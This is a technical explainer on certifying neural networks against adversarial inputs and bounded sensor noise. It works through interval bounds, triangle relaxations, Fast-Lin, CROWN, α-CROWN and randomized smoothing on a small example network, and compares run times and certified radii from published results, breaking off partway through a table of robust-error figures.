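# Certifying neural networks against adversarial inputs and sensor noise with convex relaxations and set partitioning

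## What a robustness certificate proves and why exact answers are costly

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. The set is usually a small neighbourhood around one input, such as all the images that differ from a certain photograph by at most two brightness levels in any pixel, or all the positions a pedestrian could occupy, given a sensor's reading and its maximum error. The field of computing such proofs is called neural network verification.

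Researchers certify neural networks because a trained network can be accurate on ordinary data and still fail on inputs almost identical to ones it gets right. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a network give a wrong or harmful output. For image classifiers, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Such errors are more serious in an aircraft than in a photo app. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks turn sensor data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder into advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The researchers proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. No finite number of test flights could have established this,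 because the property covers infinitely many inputs.

### The network, the inputs and the claim

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer takes the previous layer's output vector a, computes z = Wa + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every component of z. The most common one is the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when its z is positive, in which case it outputs z unchanged. When z is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer normally has no activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

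Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that without the ReLUs, the layers would collapse into a single linear map plus a constant, and bounding the output would be easy. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear. They divide the input space into regions with flat sides, and the network is linear inside each region because the same neurons are active throughout.

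The following network is small enough to work out by hand, and it has all the features that cause trouble in large ones. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The set of inputs is usually an ε-ball, meaning all points within distance ε of some centre. Its shape depends on how distance is measured. In the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change in any single component, so the ball is a box; the square of inputs in the example is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and its ball is round. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all components, which gives a diamond in two dimensions. An ℓ∞ ball therefore allows every component to change by the full ε at once, while in the other two, a large change to one component limits how much the rest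 can change.

A single number ε works well for images, where every pixel has the same scale, but poorly for a robot, because one observation may contain a position, an angle and a torque. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Everett, Lütjens and How therefore use a vector of limits, one per component. They divide each deviation by its own limit and require the norm of the resulting vector to be at most 1. A component that the robot knows exactly has a limit of 0.

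This definition applies whatever caused the input to change. Suppose a range sensor errs by at most 5 cm, whether because of electrical noise or an attacker who can shift the reading by that much. The true distance then lies within 5 cm of the reading, so a proof that holds for every point in the 5 cm ball around the reading also holds for the true distance. This requires the noise to have a hard limit. Gaussian noise has none, so there is always some chance that the error exceeds the ball's radius and the proof doesn't apply. The certificate is also stricter than noise usually requires, because it covers the worst point in the ball, which random errors seldom hit but a competent attacker will look for.

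The reachable set is the exact set of outputs that the set of inputs can produce. A specification is a limit on it. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so the standard specification is that the correct class outscores every other class for every input in the ball. Verification tools mostly handle this in reverse, by checking whether a counterexample exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each task consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The specification file describes a counterexample, such as an input in the box for which some other class scores highest, and the property holds if no input fits that description.

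Some networks choose actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, usually with later rewards discounted. In practice, a neural network estimates Q-values, with one output per action, and the ordinary policy takes the action with the highest output. Everett and colleagues compute guaranteed lower bounds on these outputs over the ε-ball around an observation, so that the agent can take the action with the highest lower bound. These bounds apply to the network's estimates, which may be far from the true Q-values if training went poorly.

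### Proofs, failed attacks and votes

Testing a network with attacks takes less computation than proving it robust, but a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish empirical defences, which seem to withstand known attacks, from certified ones. Stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences that had looked good.

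The example network shows how this can happen even with two neurons. The claim that its output never exceeds 1.99 is false, because at x1 = 1 the output is (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2 for every x2. But the counterexamples fill only about a quarter of one percent of the square, so 100 random points have a 78% chance of missing them all. An attack that follows the slope of the function uphill will usually do much better. If it starts in the quarter of the square where both neurons are inactive, though, it can't move, because the output there is flat at 0 and has no slope to follow.

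A certificate closes this gap because it covers every point in the set, including those nobody tested. Most methods that produce certificates are deterministic, meaning that the claim is certain if the reasoning and arithmetic are correct.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, gives a different kind of guarantee. It turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. To classify an input, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most frequent class. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under this noise, with p above one half, the vote provably has the same winner everywhere within ℓ2 distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, this radius is about 0.64 for p = 0.9 and about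 1.16 for p = 0.99. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples and abstains if that limit is not above one half. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per input and accepted a chance of at most 0.1% that a certified radius was wrong. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, sampling error limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ.

Smoothing scales to large networks because its formula assumes nothing about the original classifier. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The smoothed classifier reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, meaning that it was right, and certified within that radius, on 49% of the test images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to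 the underlying network, and it covers only very small changes if every pixel changes at once. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 components, so within a radius of 0.5 they can all change together by only about a third of one brightness level (out of 255).

### Sound and complete, and the price of both

A verification method is sound if its proofs are never wrong, though it may fail to find one. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question as true or false, which takes a lot of computation. Soundness makes a certificate worth having, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues report 10 points for a correct answer, whether true or false, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and a penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that always answers "unknown" is sound but would score zero.

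We can see why by trying to compute the exact range of y in the example network. Over the square of inputs, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2, so each hidden neuron can be either active or inactive. Such neurons are called undecided. The obvious exact method is to check each combination of active and inactive neurons separately, because the output is linear within each one.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Output y | Range of y in this case |
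|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover the whole square, so the exact range of y is [0, 2]. The maximum occurs along the entire edge x1 = 1. A complete method can therefore prove that y ≤ 2.1 and refute y ≤ 1.99, with (1, 0) as a counterexample.

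Two undecided neurons gave four cases, and each further undecided neuron doubles the number. Katz and colleagues note that a solver that splits on every ReLU produces 2ⁿ subproblems for n neurons in the worst case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so its worst case is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subproblems. However, the number of undecided neurons depends on the set of inputs. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both neurons of the example are always active, y equals 2·x1, and one case is enough. Smaller balls tend to be easier because they tend to leave fewer neurons undecided.

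No method can avoid exponential blow-up on every network unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. This is because, as Katz and colleagues showed, finding a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for everything in NP. The conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, is that no such method exists.

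The argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one item in every clause true. Let each input of the network stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with the items q1, q2 and q3 becomes

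1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which is 1 if any item is true and 0 if none is. Add up the values of all n clauses and ask whether the output can equal n. Anyone who could answer that quickly for every network could solve 3-SAT quickly.

The inputs of a network can be fractions, so the construction needs an extra part that forces them to 0 or 1. Without it, setting every variable to one half makes each clause sum to 1.5, so each clause has the value 1 and the output is n even for a list of clauses that no true-or-false assignment satisfies. Katz and colleagues included such a part, but the condition they imposed also holds at one half. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) identified flaws in this step and in the proof that the problem belongs to NP, and repaired both. (One condition that works is max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½, which only x = 0 and x =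 1 satisfy.) The theorem therefore stands, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Once the active neurons are known, the rest is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The hardness comes from finding which neurons are active, so the problem is easy for a network with a fixed, small number of ReLUs.

A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A certificate has to prove that no counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes this problem as coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether a counterexample does exist is NP-complete. Theorists do not expect coNP-complete problems to have short proofs in general.

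The worst case is less severe for networks with few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ on/off combinations of 100 neurons. In general, a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that enumerating these regions is close to the best possible method, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The exponent grows with the number of inputs and with depth, so enumeration can help verify a shallow controller with a handful of sensors, but not a network that takes photographs as input.

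Hard cases for exact verification are not limited to networks with finely tuned weights that a small disturbance would disrupt. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, even after independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete method has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms. The proof uses networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in which either all clauses can be true together or at least a tenth must fail, and the noise is too small to erase that gap. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks.

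Exact verification is sometimes faster in practice than the worst case suggests. Katz and colleagues could verify ACAS Xu because their search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs. But a tool that must answer every question may still need an exponential search, so the usual alternative is to let the tool leave some questions unanswered. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, an incomplete verifier gives up completeness by replacing the search with a relaxation that takes polynomial time. It computes a set that is easy to describe and certain to contain the reachable set. For the example network, it might return [0, 3] when the reachable set is [0, 2]. That proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5, although both are true.

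## Passing linear bounds through a network

Relaxation methods differ mainly in how much information they keep about each neuron. Interval bound propagation keeps the least, only a lower and an upper limit. For a neuron z = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + b, the lower limit of z is computed from the lower limit of every h with a positive weight and the upper limit of every h with a negative weight. The upper limit of z is computed with these choices swapped. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns an input range [l, u] into the output range [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating these two steps layer by layer takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

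In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2] and interval bound propagation returns [0, 4] for y. The true range is [0, 2]. For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 2, which requires x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2. The only solution, x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, lies outside the input square. The bound is loose because interval bound propagation ignores the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. In an extreme case, interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2] for h1 − h1, which is 0 for every input.

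Errors of this kind build up from layer to layer. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) describe interval bounds as requiring little computation but typically loose. Their program, Luna, still computes them first to quickly identify which neurons might be undecided.

### The triangle around an undecided neuron

To do better, a method has to track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Linear layers need no approximation, since a sum of linear functions is linear. Neurons that are active (h = z) or inactive (h = 0) throughout the input set need none either. Only the undecided neurons have to be approximated, because their graph of h against z has a bend.

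For an undecided neuron with z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation replaces the equation h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold for any ReLU. Under the third, h lies on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The approximation is worst at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). Both hidden neurons of the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so their upper line is z/2 + 1 and the error at z = 0 can reach 1. If l or u is close to 0, the triangle is thin and the approximation loses little accuracy.

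The most thorough way to use the triangles is to give all the inequalities to a linear programming solver. The variables are the inputs and the z and h of every neuron. The constraints are the equations given by the weights, such as z1 = x1 + x2, the three inequalities for each undecided neuron, and the box's limits on the inputs. The solver then finds the smallest and largest y that satisfy these constraints. For the example, it returns [0, 3]. One point that reaches the maximum has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The triangles allow this, although the real network has h1 = h2 = 1 at that input. The bound stays above the true maximum of 2 because each triangle relaxes one neuron separately.

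This full linear program has two practical drawbacks. First, it needs the limits l and u for every neuron before it can start, and finding them in a deep network is itself a bounding problem. The most careful version solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron before bounding the output. Second, a finite list of linear inequalities can describe the ℓ∞ box and the ℓ1 diamond but not the round ℓ2 ball, which needs a more general solver.

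### One line above and one below

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, found a way to do without the solver. Their method, Fast-Lin, keeps only two parallel lines for each undecided neuron:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin, so it lies partly below the triangle and loses some accuracy. But both bounds are linear, so one can start from the output and replace each hidden neuron with one of its lines, working backward layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

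The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which line to use. For an upper bound on the output, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. A lower bound on the output needs the opposite choice. In the example both coefficients in y = h1 + h2 are +1, so

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen in the interval calculation because its bounds no longer contained x2. The lower lines give y ≥ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 = x1 ≥ −1. Fast-Lin therefore returns [−1, 3]. Its upper bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but its lower bound is looser, since a sum of two ReLU outputs can't be negative. Both ranges are valid, so a tool that computes both can keep the tighter limit on each side and report [0, 3].

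A negative coefficient appears if we bound h1 − h2 over the same square instead. The upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2 give

h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − (x1 − x2)/2 = x2 + 1 ≤ 2,

and this bound is exact, since h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 at x1 = x2 = 1.

Differences like this one matter for classifiers, where the goal is to prove that one score exceeds another. Bounding the two scores separately loses accuracy. Suppose two classes have the scores s1 = h1 + h2 + 1 and s2 = h1. Interval bounds give s1 at least 1 and s2 at most 2, which is not enough to determine which score is higher. But s1 − s2 is h2 + 1, which is at least 1, so the first class always wins. Weng and colleagues bound the difference directly by subtracting one row of the last weight matrix from another before they start. LeCates and Wu write all the output conditions as one extra linear layer at the end of the network, which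 the backward substitution handles without relaxation.

### The worst point in the ball

After the substitution, a linear function aᵀx + c of the inputs remains, and its minimum over the ε-ball is the lower bound. This minimum was easy to find for the square. In general it has a closed-form formula, which Weng and colleagues gave for a single number ε. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) extended the formula to a vector of limits.

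Let x0 be the centre of the ball and write x = x0 + ε ⊙ v, where ⊙ means multiplication component by component. The point x is in the ball exactly when ‖v‖p ≤ 1. Substituting gives

aᵀx + c = aᵀx0 + c + (ε ⊙ a)ᵀv.

Only the last term depends on v. Its smallest value over all v with ‖v‖p ≤ 1 is −‖ε ⊙ a‖q, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1 (and 1/∞ counts as 0). The ℓq norm is called the dual norm of ℓp, and this property is its definition. The minimum is therefore

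aᵀx0 + c − ‖ε ⊙ a‖q,

and the maximum is the same expression with a plus sign in front of the norm.

The dual norm has a simple form for the usual balls. In the ℓ∞ case, each component of v can be −1 or 1 independently of the rest, so the worst v has the opposite sign to ε ⊙ a in every component, and the loss is the sum of the absolute values of ε ⊙ a, which is its ℓ1 norm. In the ℓ2 case, the worst v is the unit vector pointing opposite to ε ⊙ a, and the loss is the length of ε ⊙ a, which is its ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ1 case, the worst v is nonzero only in a component where ε ⊙ a has its largest absolute value, and the loss is that value, which is the ℓ∞ norm.

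Suppose a = (2, −3), the first input is a position with a possible error of 0.5 m, and the second is an angle with a possible error of 0.1 radians. Then ε ⊙ a = (1, −0.3), and the bound is below the value at the centre by 1.3 for an ℓ∞ ball, about 1.04 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. If both inputs shared one ε, it would have to be 0.5 to cover the position error, and the ℓ∞ bound would be 2.5 below the value at the centre. An input with a possible error of 0 contributes nothing to the norm.

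The same formula gives the limits l and u for the first layer, so the shape of the ball also affects the triangles. In the example network, x1 + x2 ranges over [−2, 2] on the square, about [−1.41, 1.41] on the ℓ2 disc of radius 1, and [−1, 1] on the ℓ1 diamond. Fast-Lin's upper bound on y is then 3 on the square, about 2.41 on the disc and 2 on the diamond. The true maximum is 2 on all three shapes, because each contains the point (1, 0), so the upper bound is exact on the diamond. A program that starts with the box around a disc or diamond loses some of this tightness, and Everett and colleagues mention that it can classify too many neurons as undecided.

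### Deeper networks

A neuron's lines depend on its l and u, so Fast-Lin has to work forward one layer at a time. The closed formula gives the exact limits of the first layer's z values, and these limits determine the first layer's lines. Substituting those lines backwards from the second layer to the inputs gives the second layer's limits. Each later layer needs its own substitution back to the inputs.

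Suppose the example network had a second ReLU layer with one neuron, h3 = ReLU(y − 2.5). This neuron is always inactive, since y never exceeds 2. But Fast-Lin only bounds y to [−1, 3], which gives l = −3.5 and u = 0.5, so it has to treat h3 as undecided. The upper line is 0.125 · (y + 1), and inserting y ≤ x1 + 2 gives h3 ≤ 0.125 · (x1 + 3) ≤ 0.5. Interval bounds are looser still, giving h3 ≤ 1.5. A loose bound in an early layer can thus create undecided neurons in later layers, each of which adds its own error.

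In a network with m layers of n neurons each, bounding layer k takes about k products of n × n matrices. Bounding all m layers therefore takes on the order of m²n³ multiplications, compared with about mn² to run the network on one input. This is polynomial, and almost all of the work is matrix products, which computers do efficiently.

LeCates and Wu's program skips some backward passes by keeping the interval limits where they are already exact, for example in the first linear layer or after layers without undecided neurons. They also offer a faster but less precise variant, CROWN-IBP, which takes the limits of all hidden layers from intervals and makes a single backward pass from the output. Many modern networks have skip connections, through which a layer feeds several later ones. The backward pass must then add up the coefficients from all those routes before it continues, and count each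 constant only once.

### Choosing the lower line

Fast-Lin uses parallel lines for speed. The upper and lower bounds on the output then share the same coefficients, so the program needs to compute the coefficients only once. But h ≥ αz is a valid lower bound for a ReLU for any α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses this freedom in a method called CROWN, which is equivalent to the DeepPoly analysis. CROWN keeps the upper line but chooses the lower one separately for each neuron. In the usual version, α is 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. The paper reports certified radii up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin.

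The area is only a rough guide, however, as the example shows:

| Slope α of both lower lines | Lower bound on y as a function of the inputs | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·x1 | −2 |
| 1/2 | x1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because u and |l| are both 2, the area between the lines is 4 for every slope, whether the resulting lower bound is perfect or poor. The usual tie-break is α = 1, which gives a bound of −2, worse than those from both Fast-Lin and plain intervals.

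The slopes of the lower lines can affect upper bounds too. In h1 − h2 the second neuron has a negative coefficient, so its lower line enters the upper bound. Slopes of 0 and 1/2 both give the exact maximum of 2, but a slope of 1 gives 3. The best slope therefore depends on the later weights and on the quantity being bounded, so no rule based only on a neuron's own l and u can always give the best slope.

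α-CROWN, the procedure from *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and searches for good ones. It starts with CROWN's slopes and computes the bound on the output. It then calculates how a small change in each slope would affect the bound, adjusts all the slopes slightly to tighten the bound, resets any that have left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. In the example, slopes α1 and α2 give a lower bound of −2 · max(α1, α2), so the search drives both to 0 and the bound rises to 0. The upper bound of 3 doesn't depend on the slopes, since both coefficients are positive. The final range is [0, 3], the same as the full linear program's.

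The search is a non-convex problem in general and may not find the best slopes. Worse slopes only loosen the bound, since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid one, so the user can stop after any number of steps. LeCates and Wu search separately for the lower and upper bounds because their best slopes usually differ. They also use separate slopes for each trip back from a hidden layer, which lets the search improve the limits l and u of later neurons. Some of these limits could also get worse, so their program always keeps the tightest ones found so far.

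### What the slopes mean in the linear program

The triangle's two lower edges correspond to the inequalities h ≥ z and h ≥ 0. Multiplying the first by α and the second by 1 − α, then adding them, gives h ≥ αz, so choosing the lower slope α means choosing how much weight to put on each edge.

Every linear program has a dual, which searches over such weights instead of over inputs and neuron values. Each permitted choice of weights proves a bound. In the example, adding h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 and x1 ≤ 1 proves y ≤ 3. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the best choice of weights gives the optimum of the original program, so no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the full linear program if both use the same l and u. If α-CROWN also tightens l and u, its bound may be tighter than that of a linear program that keeps the old values.

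Wong and Kolter derived one-line bounds by relaxing the network to a linear program, taking its dual, and setting the dual variables by a formula instead of searching for the best ones. This gives a valid bound without a solver. Weng and colleagues observe that, for one choice of dual variables, the procedure for computing the layer limits is identical to Fast-Lin's, although the two groups had different reasons for their choices. Wong and Kolter mainly wanted fast bounds for training networks that are easier to certify.

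According to Everett and colleagues, the true minimum is at least as large as the linear program's minimum, which is at least as large as the one-line lower bound. In the example, these three values are 0, 0 and −1 if Fast-Lin supplies the lines.

### Smooth activations

The backward substitution needs only a line above and a line below each neuron's graph, so it also works for networks whose activation functions curve smoothly and have no separate active and inactive pieces. One such function is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues derived upper and lower lines for the sigmoid and for two other S-shaped functions, tanh and arctan.

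The sigmoid curves upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. If the whole range [l, u] is positive, the straight line between the curve's two endpoints is a lower bound, and any tangent to the curve is an upper bound. If the whole range is negative, the straight line is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound.

When the range contains 0, the line between the endpoints may cross the curve. The upper bound is then the line that starts at the curve's left endpoint and touches the curve to the right of 0. The lower bound starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of 0. The touching points have no algebraic formula, so programs find them by binary search. Zhang and colleagues note that if the upper line's touching point lies beyond u, the line between the endpoints is a valid upper bound.

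For z between −2 and 2, this construction places the sigmoid between 0.204z + 0.472 and 0.204z + 0.528 (with the constants rounded outwards to keep the lines valid). The lines are only 0.056 apart, while the curve rises by about 0.76 over that range. Fast-Lin's two ReLU lines are 1 apart on the same interval, where the ReLU rises by 2. So a smooth function can be much easier to relax than a ReLU, as the sigmoid is over this range. Both of the sigmoid's lines can be adjusted, so optimising them in the style of α-CROWN typically takes two parameters per neuron, compared with one for a ReLU.

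### Run times and certified radii

To find the largest ε-ball it can certify around an input, a program tries some ε and computes a lower bound on the correct class's score minus another class's score. If the bound is positive, it tries a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one. It has to search because l and u, and hence all the lines, change with ε.

Weng and colleagues did this for 100 test images per network, each with a randomly chosen wrong class. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). The following averages are for ℓ∞ balls, with times per image on a single processor core. The attack column gives the size of the smallest change an attack needed to produce the wrong class.

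| Network | Fast-Lin radius | Linear program radius | Attack | Fast-Lin time | Linear program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 | 1.1 s | 52.7 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | infeasible | 0.130 | 2.3 s | infeasible |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | infeasible | 0.024 | 26.2 s | infeasible |
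| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | infeasible | 0.019 | 37.0 s | infeasible |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | infeasible | 0.022 | 10.6 s | infeasible |

On the smallest of these networks, the linear program certified a radius about 10% larger than Fast-Lin's but took 133 times as long. The slowdown was greater for ℓ2 balls, where the linear programming baseline took 195 seconds per image to certify a radius of 0.75, while Fast-Lin took 0.13 seconds to certify 0.63.

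The true safe radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest change the attack found. These differ by a factor of about 4 for the two-layer MNIST network and about 21 for the six-layer CIFAR network. From the table alone, we can't tell whether loose certificates or weak attacks cause the gap. But for a tiny MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex could compute the exact safe radius, which averaged 0.078. The attack found changes of size 0.081, while Fast-Lin certified only 0.031, so nearly all the gap on this network came from the loose certificate.

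Those bounds were still far better than earlier ones. An older technique, which multiplies together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, certified an average radius of 0.0026 on the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, and 0.00007 with a third layer. Training also makes a large difference. When Weng and colleagues applied Fast-Lin to a three-layer MNIST network trained on attacked images, the average radius was 0.173, almost eight times that of the same architecture after ordinary training.

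The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify an ℓ1 radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the largest safe one, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. This is a worst-case result, so good bounds may still be possible for the networks people actually use.

CROWN takes about as much computation as Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes about one minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. α-CROWN repeats the backward computation at every step of its search, so 20 steps take at least 20 times as much computation as one CROWN pass. Graphics processors make this practical. *Fast and Complete* used them to compute the optimised bounds inside a complete verifier and reported speed-ups of up to five times over the best existing tools.

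The standard implementation of α-CROWN is auto_LiRPA, a Python library. (LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis".) It supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which LeCates and Wu name as the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions. Their 2026 tool, Luna, implements intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++, so that C++ verifiers can use them without starting Python. They compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 competition, with 20 search steps for each tool and a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

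Luna and auto_LiRPA computed bounds of nearly the same width on most of the problem sets. On CPUs with 40 cores, Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. With a GPU, both finished all the problems, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna took 13 seconds per problem and auto_LiRPA took 25.

Much of Luna's advantage on small networks comes from its start-up time, which was about 0.5 seconds, compared with 4.8 for auto_LiRPA. The ACAS Xu problems took Luna 1.4 seconds and auto_LiRPA 6.2 on ordinary processors, so computing the bounds took only about a second in each case. In these comparisons, a program "finished" if it returned bounds within the time limit, whether or not they were tight enough to prove the property.

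## Why relaxed bounds are loose and how they are tightened

The full linear program returns 3 for the example network instead of 2 because it allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. Both hidden neurons have z = 1 at this input, and the point (z, h) = (1, 1.5) lies on the triangle's top edge, three quarters of the way from (−2, 0) to (2, 2).

For the first neuron, the two ends of that edge correspond to the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The point three quarters of the way from the first input to the second is (0.5, 0.5). But the triangle involves only z1 and h1, so it allows h1 = 1.5 at every input with x1 + x2 = 1, including (1, 0). The same calculation for the second neuron gives (0.5, −0.5). Each neuron's value of 1.5 is therefore a weighted average of its outputs at two real inputs, but the two averages correspond to different points in the square.

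Plotting h1 against h2 shows the effect. For any input, |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most 2, and h1 + h2 can't exceed that sum. The pairs that real inputs produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The linear program allows a pentagon that also has the corners (2, 1) and (1, 2), and 43% of the pentagon's area consists of pairs that no input produces. Adding the joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 removes all of these pairs and gives the exact bound y ≤ 2. The constraint is safe to add because it excludes no real activation, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires of any relaxation used for certification.

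### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how much of the looseness would disappear if a verifier made the best possible use of the triangles. They first proved that Fast-Lin, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's method and several others can't give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the full triangle for every undecided neuron and the tightest limits l and u that the triangles can give.

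Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the original problem gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, even though the ReLUs in the original problem are exact. They call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

To measure it, they solved two linear programs per hidden neuron for each image to get the bounds l and u, followed by one for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. For comparison, they ran Wong and Kolter's one-line bounds, an attack, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit.

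The following results show the robust error of an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one point in the ε-ball around the image. An attack gives a lower limit on this share, and a certificate gives an upper limit. The exact solver gives both, and the two are equal if it finishes in time.

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best linear program | One-line bounds |
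|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
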